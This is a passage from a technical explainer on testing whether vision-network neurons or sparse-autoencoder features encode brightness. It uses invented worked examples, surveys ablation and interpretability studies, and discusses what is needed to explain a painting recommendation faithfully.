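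## Changing images and switching neurons off

Correlations, probes and labels all rely on unaltered pictures. If every bright picture in a collection has a plain pale background and no dark picture does, no calculation can show which of the two a neuron responds to, however many such pictures are added. A partial correlation cannot separate them either, because its formula becomes 0/0 when brightness and background have a correlation of 1.

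Researchers can get around this by intervening. They can change one attribute of a picture and measure the neuron's activation to see whether it responds to that attribute. They can also change the activation directly and measure how the network's output changes.

### A test for a brightness neuron

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose two neurons, A and B, each have a correlation of 0.6 with brightness in a collection of paintings. To test them, a researcher takes 200 pictures of objects on plain pale backgrounds and makes five versions of each by adding −60, −30, 0, 30 or 60 to the red, green and blue values of every pixel. These values must stay between 0 and 255, so the researcher first halves each picture's contrast around mid-grey. This puts all values between about 64 and 191, so even the largest shifts keep them in range.

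Adding a constant to every pixel value changes average luminance by exactly that amount, because the weights in the luminance formula sum to 1. Hue, contrast, colourfulness, entropy and local binary patterns stay the same, because they depend only on differences between values or on how the values are distributed. But sharpness changes, because its formula divides by the local average luminance.

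The researcher also makes three control sets with the original average luminance. One has different hues, one has half the contrast, and one shows other scenes without plain backgrounds. The researcher must choose the hues carefully, because pure green has a much higher luminance than pure blue. The table shows each neuron's average value.

| Pictures | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| 60 levels darker | 4 | 15 |
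| 30 levels darker | 10 | 16 |
| Unchanged | 16 | 16 |
| 30 levels brighter | 22 | 16 |
| 60 levels brighter | 28 | 17 |
| Different hues, same brightness | 16 | 15 |
| Half the contrast, same brightness | 15 | 12 |
| Different scenes, same brightness | 17 | 3 |

Neuron A responds to brightness and almost nothing else. Neuron B detects plain backgrounds, and it correlated with brightness only because the two were correlated in the picture collection. Neuron A's average curve could still combine a steep rise for half of the pictures with no change for the rest, so the researcher should plot a curve for each picture.

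Repeating the test by multiplying the pixel values is also worthwhile, because this is closer to what a shorter exposure does. For the picture with luminances 50, 100, 150 and 200, subtracting 40 and multiplying by 0.68 both give an average of 85, but subtracting leaves the contrast at 55.9 while multiplying reduces it to 38. A neuron that follows average luminance should have the same value for both resulting pictures.

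To find out whether the network uses neuron A, the researcher needs an output that depends on brightness. In a network that classifies scenes, this could be the score for "ski slope". Suppose the score is 2.0 higher for the brightest versions of the pictures than for the darkest. The researcher sets neuron A to zero for both and measures the difference again. If it is now 1.5, about a quarter of the effect of brightness on this score depended on neuron A. Comparing two versions of the same picture cancels whatever neuron A adds equally to both scores. A simple ablation, which measures only the drop in score, would include that amount. Silencing other neurons with similar activity would show how much the difference changes even when neuron A is left on.

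These results support different claims about encoding. The original correlation of 0.6 shows only that the neurons correlate with brightness. The rising curve and the flat controls show that neuron A is selective for it. If a formula fitted to neuron A's values also gives the brightness of new pictures, an observer can read brightness from the neuron. Only the fall in the score difference from 2.0 to 1.5 shows that the network uses neuron A. If the difference had stayed at 2.0, neuron A might be irrelevant to this score, or other neurons might carry the same information.

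Nobody appears to have published the whole test for brightness. *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (2020) reports a similar analysis for hue, plotting the responses of single units around the colour wheel. One unit had a clear hue curve, responding to blues in general and most strongly to a hue of about 240 degrees. But it was not selective for hue alone, because it also preferred lines at angles between 0 and 45 degrees.

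### Networks at different levels of contrast

The psychologists Arash Akbarinia and Karl Gegenfurtner changed the contrast of pictures on a large scale. They multiplied every pixel value, which ranges from 0 to 1, by the contrast level k and added (1 − k)/2. At 5% contrast, black becomes 0.475 and white 0.525, a range of only 13 of the usual 255 levels.

This formula also changes brightness, because it pulls every picture towards mid-grey. A picture with an average brightness of 0.7 falls to 0.51 at 5% contrast, so a brightness neuron would respond too. Shrinking pixel values towards each picture's own average would avoid this.

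In *How is Contrast Encoded in Deep Neural Networks?*, Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner recorded which channel was most active at each position in eight networks, and counted how often it remained the most active as contrast changed. Four networks kept most of their accuracy down to 40% contrast. All four have several convolutional layers before the first max-pooling step, which keeps only the largest value in each small block. In each of them, the most active channel stayed the same least often in the last layer before this step. In Inception-V3, it stayed the same 61% of the time in that layer, compared with 98% in the fifth layer. Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner suggested that the layer before max-pooling absorbs changes in contrast and shields later layers from them.

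However, knowing which channel is most active does little to show whether the channels follow contrast. In a layer of edge detectors whose weights sum to zero, halving the contrast halves every output, apart from the added constants. The same channel remains the most active, even though every channel follows contrast closely.

The follow-up paper, Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner's *Manifestation of Image Contrast in Deep Networks* (2019), also casts doubt on the explanation. They tested thirteen networks at seven contrast levels and fine-tuned five of them (trained them a little further) on pictures with random contrast. The table gives the percentage of pictures that two of these networks classified correctly.

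| Network | 1% contrast | 5% | 15% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original | 0 | 7 | 40 | 69 | 74 |
| ResNet50, fine-tuned | 52 | 71 | 74 | 74 | 74 |
| InceptionV3, original | 0 | 49 | 74 | 77 | 77 |
| InceptionV3, fine-tuned | 60 | 75 | 77 | 77 | 77 |

At 5% contrast, the original ResNet50 keeps about 10% of its peak accuracy, while the fine-tuned one keeps 96%. Fine-tuning took only five passes through the training images, and the first pass helped most. The group also trained three kinds of network from scratch under identical conditions. Training on varied contrast helped most, and having several layers before max-pooling helped only slightly.

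The weights of the original and fine-tuned networks have a correlation above 99.9%, but many tiny changes to the weights can still have a large combined effect. For example, adding 0.001 to every weight in a filter leaves the correlation between the old and new weights at exactly 1. If the filter has 1,000 weights, their sum rises by 1, and that sum determines how the filter responds to overall brightness.

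Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner looked for where the two versions differ. On average, the first few layers had changed most. In ResNet50, one type of layer, which combines channels without using neighbouring positions, contained many filters whose old and new weights had a correlation below 0.75. But the same layers stood out whether or not the network classified a picture correctly, so they did not explain its failures at low contrast, and no single filter or layer explained these failures in any of the networks.

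A single neuron is therefore unlikely to determine how well a network recognises objects at low contrast, which is where the two versions of ResNet50 differ. There could still be a neuron whose activity closely tracks contrast in both versions without affecting this ability. The study also compared weights and activity without switching anything off. Because the two versions have the same architecture, one could copy fine-tuned filters into the original a few at a time and see how many it takes to restore the accuracy.

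### Controlled colours

Experiments on colour can control for brightness by varying luminance. In *Reconstructing visual illusory experiences from human brain activity*, Cheng, Horikawa and colleagues (2023) looked for units that respond to red in a variant of AlexNet. They showed the network discs and squares at three levels of luminance and four of saturation, from grey to full red. They selected only units that were more active for red than for grey at every luminance and every saturation above zero, then ranked these units by the size of the difference and analysed the top 5% in each layer.

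A brightness neuron could not be selected merely because the red squares were brighter, since a unit had to respond more strongly to red than to grey at all three luminances. But a unit that responds more strongly to any strong colour than to grey could be selected, because the selection did not include other hues. Taking the top 5% also always yields some units, however weak their preference for red. A test for brightness could reverse the design by requiring a unit to respond more strongly to the brighter of two surfaces at every hue and saturation.

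Cheng and colleagues then used an illusion in which the red of thin lines seems to spread into the grey area around them. They found no units that responded in the same way to real and illusory colour, so the units followed the pixels rather than what people see. Whole embeddings can also differ from human perception. In *Divergences in Color Perception between Deep Neural Networks and Humans*, Nadler, Darragh-Ford and colleagues (2023) showed several networks plain squares and stripes in random colours. The similarities between the embeddings differed markedly from people's judgements of similarity.

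A neuron's response to colour may also depend on the object. Taylor and Xu (2021), in *Joint representation of color and form in convolutional neural networks*, showed five networks 50 objects in 12 colours with equal average luminance and saturation. For each object, they measured how similar a layer's activity was for each of the 66 pairs of colours. If a layer treats colour and form independently, these similarities should be the same for every object. They were nearly the same in early layers but differed increasingly in later ones, especially in trained networks. Because the study measured whole layers, it does not show how many single neurons behave this way. But it is a good reason to test a candidate brightness neuron on many kinds of objects, particularly if the neuron is in a late layer such as fc6.

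Aubry and Russell (2015), in *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery*, measured how much a layer's values depend on colour. They rendered 3D models of cars, chairs and other objects in different colours, then split the variance of the layer's values into parts due to colour, the choice of 3D model, and the combination of the two.

The same arithmetic works for one neuron and brightness. Suppose a neuron's value is 2 for a dark picture of one chair and 6 for a light picture of it, and 4 and 12 for another chair. The overall average is 6 and the variance is 14. The averages for dark and light are 3 and 9, which have a variance of 9, so brightness accounts for 9/14 of the total variance, or 64%. The averages for the two chairs are 4 and 8, which have a variance of 4, or 29% of the total. The remaining 7% arises because brightening raises the neuron's value more for the second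 chair.

In AlexNet's fc6, object colour accounted for 24% of the variance and the choice of 3D model for 52%. In a separate experiment, background colour accounted for 16%. Both colour shares were above 29% in a network with the same architecture trained to recognise scenes. However, Aubry and Russell chose 125 colours evenly from all combinations of red, green and blue. These range from dark to light, so the colour shares include the effect of brightness. They also varied the direction of the light, but not its strength, and plotted the result without giving a share.

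Written words can also be a confounder in CLIP. In *Color in Visual-Language Models*, Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025) made 495,000 pictures of colour names, such as the word "green" in red letters on a blue background. The named colour, the letter colour and the background colour always differed, so the researchers could separate units that respond to a colour from units that respond to its name. Many units in the lower layers preferred white, grey or black, yet CLIP rarely gave these colours as an answer. Shown a white, grey or black shape on a coloured background, it named the background's colour 99.7% of the time. An attribute may therefore not affect a particular output even when many units prefer it.

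### Removing one unit at a time

The earlier ablation of attribute neurons in AlexNet removed a large part of the network at once. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed single channels from networks trained on ImageNet and on 365 kinds of scene. One channel in the last convolutional layer of the scene AlexNet responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms, with 200 test pictures per class. Removing a waterfall channel lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points.

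For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit lowers accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. With 365 classes, the largest drop will look large even if a unit has no particular role, so Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions, each a mixture of all the units in the layer, as a control. The largest drops were smaller for these random directions, which supports the idea that single units have specialised roles.

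One unit in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet responded to signs on a white background, and removing it mainly impaired recognition of ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. In a shop's catalogue, such a unit's activation could easily correlate with brightness, and the classes affected by its removal would help to show what it really detects. A true brightness neuron might be harder to recognise this way, because removing it could have small effects spread over many classes.

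Selective units are also not always important. Zhou and colleagues found that units more selective for one class tended to cause larger losses for some class when switched off. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) puts the strength of this relationship at only about 0.22 and notes that many highly selective units were unimportant. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some units matter for most classes, some for a few, and some for none.

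In fc6, removing one neuron may have even less effect because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off neurons so that the network cannot rely on any one of them. When Zhou and colleagues added dropout to the last convolutional layer, the largest drops in accuracy from removing single units became much smaller. Their standard AlexNet already used dropout in fc6 and fc7. Removing neuron 598 together with similar neurons would therefore be a better test than removing it alone. In the last convolutional layer without dropout, removing the ten most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class by more than 40 points, while removing random units made almost no difference.

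### Adding a feature to a blank picture

Researchers can also switch a feature on and observe the effect. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemma 3 and InternVL3, two models that combine an image network with a language model. They trained a sparse autoencoder to find 8,192 features in a middle layer of each image network. For each feature, they gave the network a white picture, added the feature's direction to the activity at every position, and asked the language model to describe the picture.

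The usual method gives a language model the pictures that activate a feature most, so it may describe something that merely accompanies the feature. It described one feature as "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering produced a description of dense, thin branches with berries. Ferrando and colleagues looked at the 300 features for which the two methods' scores differed most. In one version of the usual method, more than 40% of the descriptions were of animals even though steering indicated the background. Steering also found more low-level features, such as textures and repeating patterns.

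Steering produced less accurate descriptions overall, however. For Gemma 3, pictures generated from a description activated the feature more than random photographs did 68% of the time with steering and up to 79% with the usual method. Combining the two, by adding the feature while showing the most activating pictures, raised this to as much as 84%. Random directions of the same strength did much worse than real features, so the descriptions depend on what the researchers added.

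A white picture is a poor starting point for testing a brightness feature, because it cannot get any brighter. Ferrando and colleagues got similar results overall with black pictures and random noise, but they did not report a separate test for brightness. One could start from a mid-grey picture, add the feature in one run and subtract it in another, and see whether the descriptions change from "bright" to "dark". The method would also work for a single neuron, by raising one value instead of adding a direction, but it needs a language model that can take the image network's output as input, which AlexNet does not have.

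## Single neurons compared with combinations of neurons

Training might lead a network to encode brightness in a single neuron of its embedding or in a direction (a weighted combination of neurons). In the second case, a search through single neurons would find only traces of brightness.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and pictures vary independently in brightness and warmth (how red they are compared with blue). The numbers in this example are invented.

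| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark, cool | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| Dark, warm | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Light, cool | 3 | 5 | 8 | −2 |
| Light, warm | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |

Each neuron's value has a correlation of 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 with brightness, because warmth changes it as much as brightness does. The sum of the two neurons' values is 4 for both dark pictures and 8 for both light ones, so it follows brightness exactly. On a graph with one neuron on each axis, brightness increases along the diagonal.

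If brightness is the sum of the activations of k uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, each neuron has a correlation of 1/√k with brightness. For three neurons this is 0.58, the same as for neuron 598 in the study of paintings, so that neuron could be one of three that contribute equally to a perfect measure of brightness. For all 4,096 neurons it is 1/64 ≈ 0.016, about the size of the correlations expected by chance with 3,490 pictures, so testing the neurons one at a time would not reveal that the layer encodes brightness perfectly. Real neurons are correlated with each other, so these exact figures would not hold for AlexNet.

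### Rotating a layer

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most activate single neurons with those that most activate random combinations of neurons. In both cases, images that activated the same neuron or combination seemed to have something in common. The researchers concluded that there is "no distinction between individual high level units and random linear combinations". Zhou and colleagues tested this claim with their labelling method, Network Dissection.

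If single neurons are no more meaningful than combinations of neurons, a random combination should match a label as often as a neuron does. Rotating a layer replaces its neurons with combinations of them. In a layer of two neurons, a 45-degree rotation would produce their sum and difference, apart from a constant factor. Zhou and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained AlexNet, which made every new unit a mixture of all the old ones. The rotated layer matched 80% fewer distinct labels than the original. With smaller rotations, the drop was smaller.

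Rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it by rotating its own weights. To check that a network can also learn from a rotated layer, the group froze the convolutional layers of another scene-trained AlexNet and retrained its three fully connected layers from scratch. Accuracy reached 51.9% with the original units and 51.7% with the rotated ones. A network can therefore classify about equally well whether or not its individual neurons match named concepts.

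Neurons probably differ from random directions because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately. A pattern can have its own threshold, below which the network ignores it, only if it has a neuron to itself. Training conditions also matter. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's values during training, considerably reduced the number of labels. Zhou and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for the network to rotate its layers as it learns.

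The two groups may have disagreed because they checked their directions differently. One direction in the rotated layer seemed to detect heads, judging by the pictures that activated it most, but it matched heads less well across the whole collection.

The rotation test shows that neurons are better than random directions, but random directions are a weak baseline. In a layer of 256 neurons, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and any fixed direction is typically about 1/√256 = 1/16, so the two are almost perpendicular. Even if the layer had a perfect brightness direction, a random rotation would almost never produce a direction close to it. Zhou and colleagues expected some concepts to correspond to combinations of several units. The result also depends mostly on objects, because few units in that layer have colour labels.

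### Principal components in AlexNet

Comparing neurons with directions chosen to fit the data is a harder test. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared AlexNet's neurons with its principal components in *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*. The first principal component of a layer is the direction along which the layer's values vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to all the earlier components.

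An explanation is complete here if it accurately reflects what the network does. One measure of completeness is the share of a layer's variance that a set of directions covers. In fc6, the top 42 principal components cover 80% of the variance, while covering the same share with individual neurons takes the 2,782 with the highest variance. In most layers, removing the top components also lowered AlexNet's accuracy more than removing the top neurons did.

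Single neurons could not have covered more variance than the same number of principal components, because no set of perpendicular directions can. If the 4,096 neurons varied independently and equally, covering 80% of the variance would take about 3,277 neurons or principal components. Since 42 principal components are enough, the neurons mostly vary together, in a small number of patterns. A neuron that correlates with brightness is therefore probably one of many that do, and an explanation based on that neuron alone leaves out the others.

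Dey and colleagues also tested whether people can interpret the directions. For each neuron or component, they arranged image patches from one end of its range to the other. They showed 22 participants this series next to a shuffled version and asked which changed coherently from left to right. Participants did better with components than with neurons in every layer, and the difference was among the largest in fc6.

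The way the group chose the patches may have biased the comparison against single neurons. They picked a series of points along each direction and, for each point, found the patches whose activity across the whole layer was closest to it. Moving along a major component changes many values at once, but moving along a neuron's axis changes only one out of thousands, so the closest patches may depend mostly on the other neurons.

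A principal component also may not match an attribute that people would name. In the two-neuron example, brightness and warmth vary equally, so every direction has the same variance and principal component analysis does not favor the diagonal. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020), an earlier paper by the same group, gives a more realistic example using 28 artificial edge filters that differed in frequency, angle and phase (which side of an edge is dark). Principal components recovered frequency and phase but missed angle. Independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions that need not be perpendicular, recovered all three.

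The group then applied both methods to the first two layers of InceptionV1. Using independent component analysis, they found all seven attributes they expected: the same three edge properties and four colour contrasts, such as orange against blue. They had based this list on the hand-made catalogue of neurons by Olah and colleagues, and it did not include overall brightness. They judged the matches by eye, and they warn that people are more likely to notice a change they expect.

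### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A layer has at most as many principal components as neurons, but it may encode more features than that. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) describes this idea, called superposition. In superposition, each feature has its own direction, but the directions cannot all be perpendicular because there are more features than neurons.

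Four neurons can encode six features if each feature activates a different pair of neurons. For example, fur might activate neurons 1 and 2, brick neurons 1 and 3, and water neurons 1 and 4, with three more features on the remaining pairs. Neuron 1 is then polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated features, in this case fur, brick and water. Identifying which of them is present requires checking which other neuron is active.

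The scheme fails when several features occur together. If all four neurons are active, the picture could contain the features for pairs 1–2 and 3–4, or those for pairs 1–3 and 2–4. Superposition therefore works best for features that most pictures lack. The brightness diagonal does not involve superposition because it has two neurons for two attributes, although each neuron mixes brightness with warmth.

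A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the features. It takes an embedding x, computes a longer list z of feature strengths, and uses that list to rebuild the embedding as x̂:

z = ReLU(A(x − b)) and x̂ = Dz + b.

Training sets the weights in A and D and the constants in b. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. In the basic version, as Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, training minimises

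‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the features, and λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the error.

Suppose a picture of fur gives the four neurons the values 3, 3, 0 and 0, b is zero, and every feature direction has length 1. An autoencoder that used neurons 1 and 2 as separate features would need strengths of 3 and 3, a total of 6. One feature that weights the two neurons equally rebuilds the same values with a strength of √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2. The penalty therefore favours the combination if the two neurons are often active together. Many newer autoencoders replace the penalty with TopK, which keeps only the k strongest features for each input.

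### What people recognise in neurons and features

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested whether learned directions make more sense to people than neurons do. They picked 80 neurons each from ResNet50 and VGG16. For each neuron, they took the 300 pictures that activate it most and used non-negative matrix factorisation to find ten directions that together approximate the whole layer's activity on those pictures. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest. The factorisation resembles a sparse autoencoder but allows no negative weights.

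Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated the neuron or direction, nine that did not, and two new ones. They had to choose which new picture belonged with the strongly activating nine, so guessing would be right half the time. In the first experiment, people could sometimes succeed by noticing what the neuron did not respond to, such as monkeys. A second experiment therefore repeated the task with contrasting pictures from similar categories.

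| Network | Contrasting pictures | Correct for neurons | Correct for learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | any category | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50 | similar categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | similar categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Learned directions did better than neurons each time, though by fewer than ten percentage points. Most of the neurons were also fairly easy to recognise. In both networks, only performance with learned directions improved significantly in deeper layers.

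The percentages probably overstate how well people understood either kind of unit. In a follow-up, *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating pictures with ones from the middle of the neuron's range, which reveal almost nothing about the neuron. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet50. Participants in the original ResNet50 experiment could also have chosen correctly without understanding the unit, and the researchers think matching the categories only partly fixed this.

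The 2024 study also measured how concentrated each learned direction is, on a scale from 0 (all neurons weighted equally) to 1 (a single neuron). The averages were 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16. In a layer of 512 neurons, a direction that weights 166 neurons equally and gives the rest zero weight would score 0.45. The patterns that people recognised best were therefore usually spread over many neurons.

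For vision transformers, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features. Raters judged 640 displays per layer. Each display showed the pictures and patches that most activate one neuron or feature, and the raters did not know which. They gave 1 point if they could interpret it, 0.5 if they maybe could and 0 if they could not. Both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field rated features significantly higher than neurons in every layer. The researchers then described 200 features per layer by hand. Colours and lines were common in early layers, and objects were common in late ones.

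The same paper measured how much of a class score remains when the network keeps only its most important features or neurons. In a transformer trained on category labels, features preserved 94% of the score and neurons 61%, averaged over different numbers of features or neurons kept. In CLIP, the figures were 82% and 32%. This comparison may put neurons at a greater disadvantage than one in AlexNet would, because the study took them from the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. No ReLU acts on those neurons individually, so training is less likely to make each one respond to its own pattern.

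Features are not always easy to understand either. The follow-up by Colin's group tested only features, in six vision transformers, with 377 participants. People saw examples of what activates a feature, then clicked on the part of a new picture where they expected the feature to be active. On a scale where 50 is chance, the score was 86 for a transformer trained on category labels, about 80 for CLIP and DINOv3, and 71 for DINOv2 and SigLIP, a network trained on captions. Other participants described the features in words. They were most confident about DINOv2's features but agreed least on how to describe them, so confidence is a poor sign that a feature's name is right.

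Chiaburu and colleagues replaced most of the human raters with a language model. They divided each picture into 16 squares, and a second model described the squares in words. The language model used these descriptions and a feature's activity in some pictures to guess what the feature responds to, then predicted the feature's activity in other pictures. The feature's score is the correlation between its predicted and real activity.

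To check the method, the researchers gave 16 people a similar task for two features, which the language model had named "branches" and "water". Across 14 pictures, the people's scores and the model's had a correlation of 0.62, but with so few pictures the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87. The researchers then scored autoencoders trained on three vision networks. All of them reconstructed the embeddings well, accounting for at least 89% of the variance, but their average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that people can interpret the features.

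### Comparing features with known attributes

Klotz and colleagues used photographs of birds that people had already labelled with 312 attributes, such as the colour or pattern of a body part, so they did not need ratings. They trained autoencoders on embeddings from CLIP and DINOv2 and looked for features that were active when an attribute was present. Combinations of up to three features matched the labels better than the best single feature did.

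The researchers then tested the matches on pictures in which an image editor had changed one attribute of a bird, for example from a plain to a spotted breast, but kept its pose and background. A well-matched feature should become active when the attribute is added and inactive when it is removed. For TopK autoencoders trained on CLIP's embeddings of the bird pictures, increasing the number of features up to 2,048 improved the match with the labels, but the response to the edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. Many of the additional matches therefore probably depended on something that accompanies the attribute, much as a pale background accompanies brightness.

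Linear probes trained on the same attributes matched the labels much better than any of the autoencoders did. CLIP's embeddings therefore contain information about colours and patterns that the autoencoders did not isolate in a few features. The study did not test single neurons, so it does not show whether the autoencoders' features match these attributes better than single neurons do.

Image synthesis can also show what a neuron or feature responds to. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare several ways to do this. Searching for the image that activates a neuron most can produce patterns that look like no real picture. Selecting real pictures above a threshold avoids this, but many of them will be only just above it, and a small change in the threshold can change the selection. Their own method makes pictures more likely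 the more they activate the feature. If p(x) is the probability of a natural picture x and s(x) is the feature's activity, the new probability is

q(x) = p(x) exp(β s(x)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 0.5, a picture that activates the feature by 2 units more becomes e ≈ 2.7 times as likely, relative to one that doesn't.

In a two-dimensional simulation, they adjusted this method and a threshold to give the same average activity. At the highest level tested, the distance from the original distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.51 with the new method and 0.62 with the threshold. They then applied the method to DINOv3 features using a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

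One could also apply the method to a single neuron and check whether the pictures get brighter as β increases. If the neuron's activity and brightness are jointly normal, average brightness rises by β times their covariance. The generated pictures would therefore show the same relationship as a correlation, and confounders would affect both.

### Why these tests could miss brightness

None of these studies reports a test of brightness. They cover colours, edges, textures, patterns and objects, and some of their methods would probably miss a brightness feature. Colin and colleagues excluded features that are active on more than 10% of image patches, which would probably rule out one that rises steadily from dark to light. Their clicking task also suits features that are active in one place, whereas the average brightness of a picture has no location. Klotz and colleagues treated each feature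 as either active or inactive, which loses the difference between fairly bright and very bright. The descriptions Chiaburu and colleagues collected were of textures, shapes and colours.

The theory behind sparse autoencoders also fits brightness poorly. Superposition works well for features that are absent from most pictures, but every picture has some level of brightness. If brightness shared its neurons with many other features, it would constantly interfere with them. An autoencoder that can use only a few features per picture also gains little by using one for brightness every time. It might instead learn separate features for dark interiors, pale backgrounds and sunlit snow, which may not give researchers a single measure of brightness.

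Klotz and colleagues describe two known problems that could have this effect. In feature splitting, an autoencoder divides one concept among several features. In feature absorption, a general feature stays inactive in cases that a more specific one covers. For example, a "bright" feature might be inactive for snow because a "snow" feature already covers it, so the "bright" feature would correlate with brightness less than expected.

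### Features that change between training runs

A neuron is a fixed part of a trained network, but a sparse autoencoder's features also depend on how researchers trained the autoencoder. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the features change with the amount of training data. It studied language models and compared each autoencoder with a reference version trained on 500 million tokens (short pieces of text). For one type of autoencoder, only 2% of the features had a close match in the reference version after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Autoencoders trained on far less than the full data still reconstructed the model's activations almost as well as the reference version.

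Ghosh and colleagues also cite earlier work in which autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learned substantially different features. Other research they cite suggests that the features from different runs span similar spaces. If so, two autoencoders could contain the same information about brightness but divide it among their features differently. These results come from language models, and vision autoencoders may be more or less stable. Still, anyone who finds a brightness feature should retrain the autoencoder and check that the feature reappears.

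A linear probe avoids the problem when researchers can already measure the attribute, because it is trained to find the weighted combination of neurons that best predicts that attribute. Kamitani's luminance probe for DreamSim worked well, but the paper did not report how well DreamSim's best single neuron predicts luminance, so the result doesn't show how much combining neurons improves the prediction.

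A fair comparison would use fc6 and the paintings throughout. One would fit a probe, choose the best neuron, principal component and autoencoder feature, and compare how well all four predict the brightness of works by artists not used in the fitting or selection. If neuron 598 predicted brightness nearly as well as the probe, there would be little reason to use a combination of neurons instead.

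## From a neuron's match to the explanation of a recommendation

Even if neuron 598 predicted the brightness of new paintings almost perfectly, the gallery could not yet tell a customer, "We recommended this because it is bright." That explanation is a claim about how the recommender ranks paintings, so testing it requires looking at how the recommender computes its scores.

### Splitting a score by neuron

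Dominguez and colleagues compared each work for sale with everything the customer had already bought. The score of candidate i for customer u is

score(i, u) = Σⱼ cos(Vᵢ, Vⱼ),

where j runs over the customer's purchases and V is a work's fc6 embedding. A variant uses the largest of these similarities instead of their sum. The works with the highest scores become the recommendations.

The cosine's numerator, the dot product, is a sum with one term per neuron, so one can calculate exactly how much each neuron adds to the similarity. Here is an example with four neurons:

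| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
| Purchase | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | |
| Product | 12 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| Product ÷ both lengths | 0.70 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.82 |

The two embeddings have lengths √21 and √14, so their similarity is 14/√294 ≈ 0.82. Neuron 1 contributes 12/14 of it, or 86%. If the customer has bought several works, summing each neuron's terms over all the purchases still gives an exact split.

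Two pictures can remain similar without a neuron that contributes a large share of their similarity. Setting neuron 1 to zero in both pictures leaves a dot product of 2, but it also shortens both embeddings to √5. The similarity therefore falls to 2/5 = 0.40, about half its original value rather than 14% of it.

A neuron can also have a large share without affecting the ranking. Suppose another candidate has the values 4, 0, 2 and 1. Its embedding is as long as the first candidate's, and its similarity to the purchase is 17/√294 ≈ 0.99. Neuron 1 adds 0.70 to both similarities, so it cannot explain why the new candidate ranks higher. The difference comes entirely from neurons 3 and 4.

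With 4,096 neurons, a single one is unlikely to supply anything close to 86% of the dot product. Neuron 598's highest value in the collection is 49.66, so if two pictures both had that value, the neuron would add 49.66² ≈ 2,466 to their dot product. If 1,000 other neurons had values of 10 in both pictures, they would add 100,000, and neuron 598's share would be 2.4%. The figures for the other neurons are invented because the paper does not report how much each neuron contributes to the scores, but anyone with the embeddings could easily calculate it.

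### From the neuron to "because it is bright"

Suppose that neuron 1 in the example has the same correlation with brightness as neuron 598, 0.58, and that its values over the collection have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. If the candidate is one standard deviation brighter than average, a straight-line prediction from its brightness gives the neuron a value of 1 + 0.58 × 2 = 2.16, while the real value is 4. If the purchased picture has average brightness, the predicted value is 1 and the real value is 3.

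With the predicted values, the neuron would add 2.16 × 1 = 2.16 to the dot product instead of 12, so most of its contribution would come from whatever else it responds to. If the neuron is mostly responding to pale backgrounds, both pictures might be pencil drawings on white paper. A customer who read the explanation "because it is bright" would expect sunlit beaches too, but the recommender might never show one.

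Multiplying the two values also does not measure whether two pictures are equally bright. Two very dark paintings are about equally bright, but a neuron that is active only for bright pictures is zero for both, so it adds nothing. For a customer who likes dark paintings, neuron 3916 would be a better candidate for an explanation because it tends to be more active for dark pictures.

### Conditions for a faithful explanation

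*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) asks for explanations of vision models that people can understand, that controlled experiments can test, and that allow precise intervention. Applied to neuron 598 and a recommended painting, these criteria suggest three conditions:

- The neuron supplies much of the painting's score, and more than it supplies to works that rank lower.
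- The neuron's value changes when researchers change a picture's brightness and little else.
- Changing the painting's brightness changes its rank.

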